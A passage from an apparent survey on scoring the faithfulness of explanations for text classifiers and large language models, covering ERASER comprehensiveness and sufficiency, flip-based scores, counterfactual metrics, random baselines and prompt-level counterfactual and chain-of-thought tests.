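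Large language models can also lose much of their input without changing their answers. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts, which give a model worked examples of a task before a new example to solve. It removed an average of 65.3% of the characters while preserving the content of the output. The two models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated the most removal, averaging 85.8% and 79.1%. The paper attributes this to size, though Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, tolerated less than a Llama model with 8 billion.

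A shortened prompt like this may look like nonsense but work for reasons other than a shallow regularity, an accident or an exploit. A large model may already be able to do the task, so the examples add little. Some shortened text is also easier to understand than it looks. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) notes that people can often work out the meaning of telegraphic language, and found that most of the models it tested did as well on four language tasks with the least important 20% of the prompt removed.

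Some fragments do not keep the answer, however. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) shortened questions by fixed grammatical rules instead of searching for deletions that kept the answer. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on arithmetic, science, common sense and reading questions. The mildest rule removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Stricter rules kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, then only nouns and numbers, and finally only the first 15 of those. Each version was a sub-sequence of the one before.

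Accuracy fell as the rules became stricter, in the worst cases to single digits. Several models also wrote longer answers to questions with missing words. In input reduction, by contrast, the remnant always keeps the prediction because the search rejects any deletion that changes it. But answers under the strictest rule were limited to 20 tokens, compared with 400 for complete questions, so some of the failures may be answers that were cut short.

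Partial-input tests have become harder to interpret now that models can reason about what is missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), 12 reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing only the choices. Their written reasoning included recalling facts, eliminating options and looking for patterns among the choices. In one example, replacing the correct answer with a kitchen item, such as a gas stove, made the model fail, presumably because the original answer had stood out from the other choices, which were kitchen items. The written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer, but edits like this one test the suspected strategy directly. A model can therefore answer correctly from a fragment by making a sensible guess about the rest, and still use the question when it is shown.

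## How are such explanations scored?

Two methods often pick different words to explain the same prediction. To compare the methods, researchers usually repeat the keep test and the removal test on each method's words, over many texts, and summarize the results in a number. They intend the number to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used.

### Confidence lost

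The most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who in *ERASER* assembled seven collections of English texts in which people had marked the passages that support each label. An explanation can match these passages even if the model ignored them, so the benchmark also needed scores that depend only on the model. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full input *x*. As before, *x<sub>S</sub>* is the input with only the part *S* visible, and *x*<sub>rest</sub> is the input with *S* hidden. The two scores are

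comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*<sub>rest</sub>)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x<sub>S</sub>*).

Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when the part is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when shown only the part, so a low value is good, despite the name. Either can be negative, which means the model became more confident.

The toy sentiment model produces a score, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>), converts into a probability. The review "not bad, great cast" scores 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.924 for "positive". The threshold score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

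| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Flips when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.302 | 0.107 | no |
| not | 0.547 | 0.547 | yes |
| not, great | 0.848 | 0.107 | yes |
| not, bad | 0.107 | 0.302 | no |
| cast | 0 | 0.547 | no |
| the whole review | 0.547 | 0 | yes |

"Great" has the better sufficiency score and "not" the better comprehensiveness score, as expected, since "great" is a sufficient part and "not" is a necessary one. The pair "not" and "great" does at least as well as either word on both scores. Its comprehensiveness is higher than the whole review's, because hiding only the pair leaves "bad" visible, and "bad" is evidence for the other label.

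The table also shows some limits of these scores. "Not" and "cast" have the same sufficiency, although "not" can decide the label and "cast" never matters. The whole review has perfect sufficiency, so the score means little unless the explanation is short. Comprehensiveness does not detect redundant evidence. Under the second toy model, hiding either word in the review "superb, great" does not lower the model's confidence.

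Because the scores use probabilities, they also depend on how confident the model was before anything was hidden. If hiding a word lowers the model's raw score from 10 to 5, the probability falls by only 0.007. A fall from 0.5 to -0.5 lowers the probability by 0.245 and flips the label. The same evidence can therefore seem much less important in an emphatic review than in a lukewarm one.

### How many words to hide

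Many methods rank all the words instead of choosing a set, so someone has to decide how many of the top words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes use the average length of the passages that people marked in the same dataset. Their other solution is to average over several lengths, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens:

average comprehensiveness = (1/5) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without its top *q*%)].

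Average sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that the model sees only the top *q*%. Later papers use this five-term average, but the formula in *ERASER* has a sixth term and divides by six. If the sixth term stands for an empty selection, it adds nothing to the comprehensiveness sum, so the average is one sixth lower. In the sufficiency sum, it would add the full loss from hiding everything.

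In the four-word review, the four smallest percentages each round up to one word, and 50% is two words. A ranking that starts with "not" and then "great" has an average comprehensiveness of 0.607 and an average sufficiency of 0.459. With "great" before "not", the figures are 0.411 and 0.107. The first ranking is therefore better on comprehensiveness and the second is better on sufficiency, although neither contains a mistake.

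DeYoung and colleagues applied the scores to a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. They ranked the words in each review by attention weights, by gradients, by LIME and at random. They measured agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve, as in the TimePNS comparison, treating the words people had marked as the important ones.

| Source of the ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
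|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people, but LIME does better on both of the other scores, which is a good reason not to use agreement with people as a measure of faithfulness. The random row is just as important, because without it readers couldn't tell whether a score was bad. On a version of SNLI in which people had marked the important words, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 of a random ranking.

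### Scores that count flips

Two other scores ask whether the label changes. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give formulas for both in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. If *c* is the predicted class and *n* the number of words, they are

top-word flip = 1 if *c*(*x* without its top word) ≠ *c*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

flip fraction = the smallest *k*/*n* for which *c*(*x* without its top *k* words) ≠ *c*(*x*), or 1 if there is none.

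If a ranking of the words in the four-word review puts "not" first, its top-word flip is 1 and its flip fraction is a quarter. If it puts "great" first and "not" second, its top-word flip is 0 and its flip fraction is a half.

These scores are easier to interpret than a loss of 0.302, but they discard a lot of information. If a ranking puts "not" first, the flip fraction is a quarter regardless of the order of the other three words, so putting "cast" second scores as well as putting "great" second. The flip fraction also penalizes correct rankings when evidence is redundant. In "superb, great", the label flips only after both words are removed, so every ranking has a flip fraction of 1, the same as if the label never flipped.

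The flip fraction can also be high when removing fewer words would flip the label. If a ranking of the four-word review starts with "bad", "not" and "great", its flip fraction is three quarters, although hiding its second word alone would have flipped the label.

### Scoring a counterfactual

When the explanation is a changed input, as with MiCE or CONFETTI, researchers usually report four properties. Definitions vary, but typical ones are:

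- Validity is the share of changed inputs that get the intended class, or any new class if the method has no particular target.
- Sparsity is the number or share of elements that the method changed, so fewer is better.
- Proximity is the distance between the original and the changed input, such as the number of word edits or the Euclidean distance between two time series.
- Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles real data, for instance how probable a language model finds the text or how far a series is from its nearest real neighbor.

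Removing "not" from the four-word review is valid and changes one word. Removing "bad" and "great" is also valid but changes two. Removing only "great" changes one word but is invalid. When deletion is the only edit, sparsity and proximity are both measured by counting the deleted words.

Different distance measures can rank the same time-series counterfactuals differently. Suppose one method shifts each of 100 readings by 0.1 and another changes a single reading by 2. The shift is closer to the original by Euclidean distance (1 compared with 2), but it alters every reading, and its absolute changes sum to 10, compared with 2 for the single change. A claim that one counterfactual is closer than another is therefore incomplete without the distance measure.

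Validity is also easy to inflate, because replacing the whole input with a real example of the other class is always valid and plausible but explains nothing. Sparsity can mislead if a study computes it only for the inputs where a method succeeded, since a method that fails on hard cases can then seem to make smaller changes than one that solves them.

Plausibility has a second meaning in this literature. DeYoung and colleagues call an *explanation* plausible if people agree with it. The counterfactual "bad, great cast" is implausible as a review, but a reader may still find "the model needed the word 'not'" a plausible explanation.

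None of these four properties measures faithfulness. A valid counterfactual shows that the change was enough to produce the new label, but the original words may not have been the reason for the old label, as with MiCE's edits to film ratings.

### Allowing for the default class

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the ERASER scores to passages that people had marked in six datasets. In one dataset, the task is to detect personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. Harmless comments usually contain nothing to mark, so their human explanations are often empty. RoBERTa's confidence hardly changed when it received only these nearly empty explanations, because it predicted "no attack" by default, even with all the text hidden.

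Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each loss with the loss from hiding the whole input, *x*<sub>∅</sub>:

normalized comprehensiveness = [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*<sub>rest</sub>)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*<sub>∅</sub>)]

normalized sufficiency = 1 − [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x<sub>S</sub>*)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*<sub>∅</sub>)].

They set values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. They also reverse the sufficiency scale so that a high value is good. After this correction, the markings on harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty explanation.

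For the four-word review, hiding every word lowers the model's confidence in its prediction by 0.547. "Great" then has a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.552 and a normalized sufficiency of 0.805, while "not" has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 loses some information. The pair "not" and "great" would otherwise have a comprehensiveness of 1.55, but this is reduced to 1, the same as for "not" alone. "Bad" shown alone is strong evidence against the label, but its normalized sufficiency is 0, the same as that of "cast". The formulas are also undefined when the model is no more confident in its prediction than it is with an empty input, because the denominator is then zero.

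Human markings did not do especially well on these scores. On five of the six datasets, they had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, both much simpler and less accurate models. Some low scores were due to incomplete markings. For a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the marked words left out the album's title. Other low scores were due to the model. In one example, one sentence described a man who "sits" on a couch, another had him "laying" on it, and people marked those two words as the contradiction. This reasonably explains the correct label, but the model lost nearly all its confidence when given only those words.

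A model can lose confidence without losing accuracy. On MultiRC, a set of reading questions, the human markings scored 0.85 for sufficiency on Carton and colleagues' reversed scale, where 1 is best. Yet RoBERTa answered more accurately when it was given only the marked sentences, probably because the other sentences had distracted it. When the researchers also trained the model on marked text alone, accuracy on marked text improved on four of the six datasets, so part of the loss in the ordinary test came from the model's unfamiliarity with such short inputs.

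Carton and colleagues found that even a single model's scores kept shifting during training after its accuracy had settled. A small difference in score between two explanation methods could therefore depend on when training stopped.

### Telling padding from redundancy

A single score cannot show whether an explanation contains useless words, so Carton and colleagues remove a growing random share of its words and recalculate both scores each time. How quickly the scores worsen helps identify the kind of evidence.

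| The explanation contains | Sufficiency worsens | Comprehensiveness worsens |
|---|---|---|
| only a few words, each useful alone | quickly | quickly |
| redundant words | slowly | quickly |
| irrelevant words | slowly | slowly |
| words that work only together | quickly | slowly |

The toy models match the middle and last rows. If "great" is dropped from the explanation "superb, great", "superb" still preserves the prediction when shown alone. But in the removal test, hiding only "superb" leaves the label positive because "great" is still in the text. If "bad" is dropped from the explanation "not bad" for the review "not bad", "not" alone fails to preserve the prediction. Hiding "not" still flips the label, because "bad" is not favorable without it.

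By this measure, human markings for sentiment and personal attacks were mostly redundant. Markings for reading comprehension questions and sentence pairs depended more on combinations of words, which makes sense because these tasks compare two texts.

### Can the scores recognize a random explanation?

Different scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a small convolutional network classified the sentiment of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations, the one from LIME was best by flip fraction and worst by sufficiency, while the reverse was true of the one made by hiding one word at a time.

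To find out which scores are more trustworthy, Chan and colleagues tested how often each score was better for a real explanation than for a random one. They used two sentiment datasets and one of news topics, with a BERT model and a convolutional network for each. For every combination of dataset and model, they drew 8,000 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation came from a method picked at random from LIME, versions of gradients and integrated gradients, and hiding one word at a time. The other gave each word a random weight between 0 and 1.

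Besides the four scores above, two scores based on correlations were tested. The first correlates the words' weights with the model's remaining confidence when the words are hidden. The second adds words back, starting with the least important, and correlates their weights with the model's rising confidence. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Score | Real explanation preferred, BERT | Real explanation preferred, CNN | Model runs per text |
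|---|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| correlation, adding words | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| correlation, hiding words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| top-word flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do well here and take little compute. The flip fraction does worse, which they attribute partly to predictions of the default class, since these may never flip however good the ranking is.

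The top-word flip fails in about nine pairs out of ten, mostly because of ties. Hiding one word rarely flips a label, so in most pairs the tested explanation and the random one both get 0, which Chan and colleagues count as a failure. A fairer test would also give the success rate among the pairs where the two values differ. The top-word flip may be quite reliable on the few texts where it applies, though it would still be useless for the rest.

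The test assumes that the real explanations are more faithful than the random ones, which nobody has verified pair by pair. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with probability at most *ε*, the estimated success rate is off by at most *ε*. For example, if 5% of the pairs were in the wrong order, the estimated success rate of 76.7% could be off by up to 5 percentage points. The bound is reassuring only if *ε* is small, and the methods' mixed results against random rankings in *ERASER* give some reason to doubt that it is.

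The choice of methods may also have favored comprehensiveness. Hiding one word at a time ranks words by how much confidence the model loses without each one, which is comprehensiveness for a single word. LIME also learns its weights from texts with some words hidden. Beating a random ranking is an easy test, since a researcher usually has to choose between two sensible methods whose scores are close.

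### Hiding words in proportion to their weights

The ERASER scores treat all the selected words alike. If one method gives "great" a weight of 0.9 and "not" 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each, hiding the top two words has the same effect for both. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft versions of the scores that use the weights themselves. Instead of hiding whole words, they set random entries of each word's embedding to zero:

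*x*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *x<sub>i</sub>* ⊙ *e<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of word *i*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is a list of zeros and ones that multiplies the embedding entry by entry. For soft sufficiency, each entry of *e<sub>i</sub>* is 1 with probability *a<sub>i</sub>*, the word's weight, so important words stay mostly intact. For soft comprehensiveness, the probability is 1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*, so important words have the most entries set to zero. The remaining steps use the normalized formulas of Carton and colleagues. This method doesn't require choosing a length for the explanation, and Zhao and Aletras expect the altered inputs to be less off-distribution because no word is removed entirely.

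They repeated the comparison with random explanations on four datasets, using five explanation methods based on attention, gradients or differences in a network's activity. On average, the real explanation scored better than the random one in 52.9% of pairs under soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% under the ordinary normalized version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% for the soft version and 34.9% for the normalized one.

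The soft scores are better in this comparison, but three of the four figures are below one half, and the fourth is barely above it. The ordinary scores are also far below the roughly 75% that Chan and colleagues found. Ties may explain part of the difference, because cutting off values at 0 and 1 makes them more common and the test counts them as failures. The methods and datasets also differed. Some of these explanations may also have been no more faithful than random ones, in which case they should not have scored higher. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

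Because of how soft scores are calculated, raising all the weights can also improve them without improving the ranking of the words. If an explanation gives every word a weight of 1, soft sufficiency leaves the whole text intact and soft comprehensiveness erases all of it, so the explanation gets a perfect score on both without identifying which words matter. To prevent this, the researcher has to put the weights of all methods, including the random weights used for comparison, on a common scale before scoring.

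### What does the sufficiency score measure?

A good sufficiency score does not necessarily show that the chosen words are informative, because the score is a difference between two predictions, and one of them depends on the words that were not chosen. The toy model always gives "great" alone a probability of 0.818 for "positive". Yet the sufficiency of "great" is 0 in the review "great cast" and 0.107 in "not bad, great cast", because the surrounding words differ.

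Kamp and colleagues tested this with words that people had marked as important. They reasoned that if a low sufficiency score identifies informative words, a model should find those words easy to recognize and should benefit from having its attention directed to them during training. Neither prediction held up. The score had no clear relation to how well the models could learn to pick out the marked words.

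Kamp and colleagues also compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the model's confidence fell most when it was given only the marked words, with the tenth that had the lowest. On the task where directing attention had helped BERT most, the version trained that way was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-scoring texts, the opposite of what one would expect. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT, each on the task where directing attention had helped that model most. They conclude that the score reflects the effect of the surrounding words, and they rename it "contextual impact".

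The calculation may produce part of that gap. Their worked example uses the probability of the *correct* label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted label. When a model misclassifies a text, the correct label already has a low probability that cannot fall much further, so the text can hardly get a high score. High-scoring texts will then mostly be ones the model classified correctly, whatever the marked words contribute. The more general point still holds because it follows from the definition. Sufficiency can help compare two explanations of the same prediction, but an isolated value reveals little about how informative the words are.

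### Searching for the best score

If sufficiency defines a good explanation, one can search directly for the words with the best sufficiency, without using LIME or gradients. Hase and colleagues did this on six text datasets, fixing the share of words to show or hide and searching for the best set of that size. Their most successful method, Parallel Local Search, runs several searches in parallel, each improving a candidate set through small changes. They compared it with three other searches of their own, with established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, and with random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. All the methods had the same computing budget.

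Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It beat the next best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and up to 17 points for comprehensiveness. The established methods' poor results are more surprising. Trying random sets of words may work as well as running LIME for finding a small set that preserves the model's confidence.

A higher score is direct proof that the search's ten words preserve more of the model's confidence than another method's ten, even though the search optimized for that score. But using the score as evidence that the search's explanations are more faithful is circular, because the other methods didn't optimize for it.

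The one-word question "did" from the previous section illustrates the danger. It raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91, so its sufficiency is -0.13, which is better than the 0 it would score if confidence had not changed. A search for good sufficiency would favor this explanation, though it is doubtful that "did" was the reason for the original answer. Training the model on partly hidden texts, as Hase and colleagues did, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

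The comparisons that favored SIS and TimePNS are also partly circular. A researcher can make such comparisons more convincing by testing the chosen words with a replacement value that the search never used, or with a score it did not optimize. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis (2026), gives a reason to do so. In its experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out steps before its answer, training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others.

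### Comparing with a known answer

Another approach is to create a case where the important features are known in advance. For example, an investigator could insert the word "lamp" into some of the training reviews and label them positive, regardless of their content. If the trained model then classifies a negative review as positive because it contains "lamp", a good explanation of that prediction should contain "lamp".

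The investigator first has to confirm that the model learned the planted rule, for instance by adding "lamp" to negative reviews and checking that the predicted labels flip. Otherwise an explanation that leaves out "lamp" may be correct. A single conspicuous word is also easy to find. To test whether a method can handle combinations, the investigator could plant a rule that requires two words to appear together, or in a certain order.

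Synthetic data can serve the same purpose, as did the artificial time series in which the important stretches were known. For future work, Chan and colleagues suggest using a model simple enough to read, such as a linear one. Sun used synthetic tests to see whether highlighted words show how a language model uses passages supplied with a question. Highlights that scored well on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of how the model used the passages.

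As the toy model shows, knowing a model's formula can still leave several defensible explanations, though it rules out "cast". Knowing the formula is therefore most useful for catching explanations that include irrelevant features or miss the only relevant one.

When no answer is known, the simplest safeguard is to compare the chosen part with random parts of the same length. In the four-word review, a word picked at random has an average comprehensiveness of 0.239 and an average sufficiency of 0.512. "Great", at 0.302, is only slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness, and "not", at 0.547, is slightly worse than chance on sufficiency. The random parts should also have the same shape, so a contiguous phrase should be compared with random phrases, since scattered words may cover more of a text's topics. If a method tried a thousand sets before choosing one, its choice should be compared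 with the best of a thousand random sets, not the average one.

Length also affects how well the scores work. Zhao and Aletras found that, on short texts, the ordinary scores became better at identifying random explanations as the explanations got longer, and then became worse again. They suggest that beyond a certain length, a random selection contains enough evidence to preserve the prediction, so a good explanation cannot do much better.

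### What to state alongside a score

A score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the details of the test. Anyone who publishes one should state:

1. What counts as an element, what replaced the hidden ones, and whether the model saw partly hidden inputs in training.
2. Which class the probability refers to, the predicted or the correct one, and what the model predicts when everything is hidden.
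3. The formula, including any normalization or cut-off, and whether a high or a low value is good. Even Hase and colleagues define sufficiency as better when low and then write their search as a maximization.
4. How much of the input the explanation covers, and how the calculation rounds percentages in short texts.
5. Results for both showing and hiding the part, with flips counted separately from losses of confidence.
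6. The result for random parts of the same length and shape, and how much it varies between draws.
7. How many times each method ran the model, and whether it optimized the score that judges it.
8. How many inputs each method failed to explain, and whether the averages include them.
9. For a counterfactual, the intended class, the distance measure, and the method used to judge whether the changed input is realistic.
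10. How much the scores vary when the same model is trained again from another random seed.

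## What do these tests show about large language models?

A sequence classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time, but a large language model usually writes text by drawing each token at random from a set of likely ones, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. A sentiment classifier rated many of the stories as negative, but others as positive. A flipped rating after hiding "horrible" would therefore mean little, because running the same prompt again could also flip it.

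### Giving generated text a label

Goethals and colleagues name four difficulties in applying counterfactual explanations to large language models. The output is a document rather than a class. Most search methods treat the input as an unordered set of features. The explanations depend on how one divides the prompt and what replaces the hidden pieces. The output also varies from run to run.

They deal with the first difficulty by passing the generated text to a classifier and treating the language model and classifier as one system. For the second and third, they let the investigator choose the pieces and the replacement. In their own tests, the pieces are words or sentences, and the replacement is underscores. For the fourth, they run each prompt many times and combine the classifier's results into one number, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic outputs. A prompt-counterfactual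 explanation is a minimal set of pieces whose removal moves this number across a threshold.

If the threshold is an average sentiment of zero, "horrible" explains the negative dog stories, because the average is positive without that word. Many of the stories are still negative, though. Someone who wanted almost no very negative stories would need a different measure, and might then get a different explanation or none.

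The search works as follows when the unit is a word:

1. Run the full prompt several times, and stop if the combined score does not exceed the threshold.
2. Hide each word in turn, run each altered prompt equally often, and record the score.
3. Report every word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining words into sets. Test small sets before large ones and, among sets of equal size, start with the words that lowered the score most.
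5. Report each set that succeeds, skip any larger set that contains it, and stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Unlike SEDC, this search tests every pair of words before any set of three, so it won't miss a shorter explanation unless random variation between runs skews a result or time runs out. But a 20-word prompt has 20 single words and 190 pairs, and testing each ten times means generating 2,100 texts.

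### Politics, toxicity and gloomy stories

Goethals and colleagues tried the search on two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. In the first case study, the models wrote articles for news headlines, and a classifier labeled each article left, center or right. The study covered headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, a choice they describe as arbitrary. A set of words counted as an explanation if removing it left fewer than five articles in ten leaning right.

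For one headline, "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in eight runs out of ten. With Llama, hiding "RFK" reduced this to three. With OLMo, hiding "Trump" or "Democrat" reduced it to zero, but hiding "to" reduced it to one. "To" has no political meaning, so the underscore that replaced it may have changed how the model continued the text.

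Even with repeated runs, an explanation can arise by chance. In the toxicity study, the models completed each prompt 100 times, and an explanation had to bring the number of toxic outputs below five. OLMo gave six toxic outputs for one 17-word prompt about the news site Breitbart. If the true rate is 6%, another 100 runs of the unchanged prompt would give fewer than five toxic outputs about 28% of the time. Hiding each of the 17 words in turn would then produce nearly five explanations on average, even if no word had any effect. The five explanations the search reported are more convincing because each left only zero or one toxic output, but the search lists the lowest scores first, which favors scores that are low by chance. Rerunning each reported explanation with new samples would be a simple safeguard.

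Goethals and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful for changing OLMo's output.

| Test | Starting point | Comparison | Guided by the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-leaning articles after replacing words with synonyms | 49.8% | – | 31.4% |
| toxic outputs from new prompts built around five words | 0.6% | 2.3% (words from toxic prompts) | 3.0% |
| average negative sentiment after paraphrasing sentences | 0.39 | 0.31 (random sentences) | 0.28 |

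The first test used 100 new headlines that contained many of the 20 words most strongly tied to right-leaning articles. These headlines led to more right-leaning articles than random ones did (49.8% against 38.3%), but this could be because they covered more partisan topics. Replacing the words, for instance "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister", lowered the share of right-leaning articles to 31.4%. This is better evidence that the wording matters, because the topic stays the same. A control that replaced other words in the same headlines would make the evidence stronger.

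The sentiment test shows why such a control matters. Paraphrasing random sentences achieved most of the improvement, partly because 31.6% of those sentences were also in the explanation. The toxicity result is weaker because, with 100 new prompts in each group and standard deviations of about 14 and 16 percentage points, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

Like SEDC, the search returns nothing when the behavior is the model's default, for instance if the model leans to the right whatever the prompt. Goethals and colleagues point out that this is also informative, since it suggests that the behavior comes from the system rather than the prompt's wording.

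### Triggers that work in many prompts

In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) look for sub-sequences that lead to the same false statement in many different prompts, whereas a removal test examines one prompt. In their main example, the language model Olmo-7B completes a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. The text ends with "He is El", and the model adds "ton John". A correct answer would have been Elvis Crespo. Elton John was not born in New York, but he composed songs for *The Lion King*.

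Sun and colleagues measure the association between a sub-sequence *s* of the prompt and a false output *o* as

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ P(*o* appears | the prompt contains *s*) / P(*o* appears) ].

If a false answer appears in 2% of all outputs but in 40% of those for prompts containing *s*, the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3. Nobody can run a model on all possible prompts, so researchers estimate the association by placing parts of the original prompt in many random contexts and counting how often the false answer reappears.

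The four-word review shows how this differs from a flip within one context. Suppose all eight combinations of "not", "bad" and "great" are equally common. Half of them are positive.

| Visible part | Positive when the part is visible | Ψ for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3 of 4 | 0.41 |
| not | 3 of 4 | 0.41 |
| bad | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| not, bad | 2 of 2 | 0.69 |
| not, great | 2 of 2 | 0.69 |

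The two robustly sufficient pairs get the highest possible score. "Great" and "not" score the same, although only "great" is sufficient and only "not" is necessary in the full review. The measure therefore shows which parts tend to produce an output across contexts, but not which part the output depended on in a given prompt. For example, Olmo-7B might have named Elton John from "successful singer" and "El" alone. Hiding "Lion King" would then not change the answer, even though those words generally make that answer more likely.

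Sun and colleagues report that their method finds more causal sub-sequences than standard attribution methods, which score each token within one prompt. We should expect some of this advantage when the test is whether a false output recurs in new contexts, because their method searches for sub-sequences that make it recur. They also found matching associations between the triggers and the false answers in Olmo's training data, which is more independent support.

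Sun and colleagues also propose, more broadly, that a model hallucinates when the prompt's sub-sequences are more strongly associated with a false answer than with the true one. Their formula adds up Ψ for every sub-sequence in the prompt and assumes that the sub-sequences appear independently. Overlapping sub-sequences cannot be independent, and for the full toy review the formula gives "positive" a probability of 9. They offer this account as intuition, not as a rigorous proof, and the tracing method does not require the formula to be exact.

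### Which reasoning steps does an answer need?

Researchers can also apply these tests to the steps in a model's chain of thought. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a chain sufficient if it leads to the correct answer, and a step necessary if replacing it tends to make the answer wrong. It combines the two criteria using Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

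Their method first checks that the whole chain gives the correct answer. It then takes each step in turn, has a language model write a different step in its place and continue from there, and repeats this *k* times. Another model scores each new chain for its logic as well as its answer. If *V* is that score, the estimate for the step is

PNS ≈ 1 − (1/*k*) Σ *V*(new chain).

The method drops the step unless the estimate is above a threshold. The table shows the average number of steps and the share of correct answers before and after pruning. In the Qwen columns, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote both the original chains and the replacements. In the DeepSeek columns, the reasoning model R1 wrote the original chains and V3 wrote the replacements.

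| Problems | Steps, Qwen | Correct, Qwen | Steps, DeepSeek | Correct, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| school arithmetic | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% | 6.7 → 3.2 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| common sense | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% | 7.6 → 3.1 | 87.1% → 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| AIME competition | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

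The pruning uses the correct answer, so the higher accuracy here is not evidence that shorter reasoning is better. The method also prunes only chains that reach the correct answer, and most of Qwen's competition solutions did not, so we can't conclude from the 12.3 steps left in them that nearly all the steps were needed.

A fairer test is whether pruned chains are useful for training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 pruned chains and, separately, on the same chains unpruned. On MATH-500, Phi-4-mini-reasoning went from 85.8% correct to 86.7% with the pruned chains but fell to 59.8% with the unpruned ones. A small DeepSeek model did better with the unpruned chains, scoring 81.6% against 78.2% with the pruned ones, but it also wrote 54.7 steps per problem instead of 33.1.

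A dropped step may still have mattered to the original answer. When the method replaces a calculation, the model can redo it in a later step, just as a fluent completion can restore a hidden word. The test therefore measures whether the model can reach the correct answer without a step, not whether it used the step originally. It considers only the correct answer, so it also cannot explain why a model reached a wrong one.

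### Asking a model to flip its own answer

An investigator can skip the search and ask the language model itself for a small edit that would change its answer, then run the model on the edited text to check whether it does. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven models and six datasets. In one example, Llama 70B correctly answered 16 to an arithmetic problem about the weight of a box of sweets. When they asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed an initial weight of 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

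They tested each edit in two ways, once with the model seeing only the edited text and once with the original answer and the request for an edit also visible in the conversation. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer, first with the earlier conversation hidden and then with it visible.

| Task | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film reviews | 94%, 86% | 98%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
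| relation between two sentences | 87%, 69% | 84%, 98% | 23%, 29% |
| income from census data | 67%, 99% | 53%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| school arithmetic | 13%, 61% | 0%, 86% | 6%, 85% |

On arithmetic problems, the models rarely reached the target number unless they could see the conversation. The conversation contained that number, so a model could repeat it without solving the edited problem. Hiding the conversation therefore gives a better test of whether an edit changes the model's answer.

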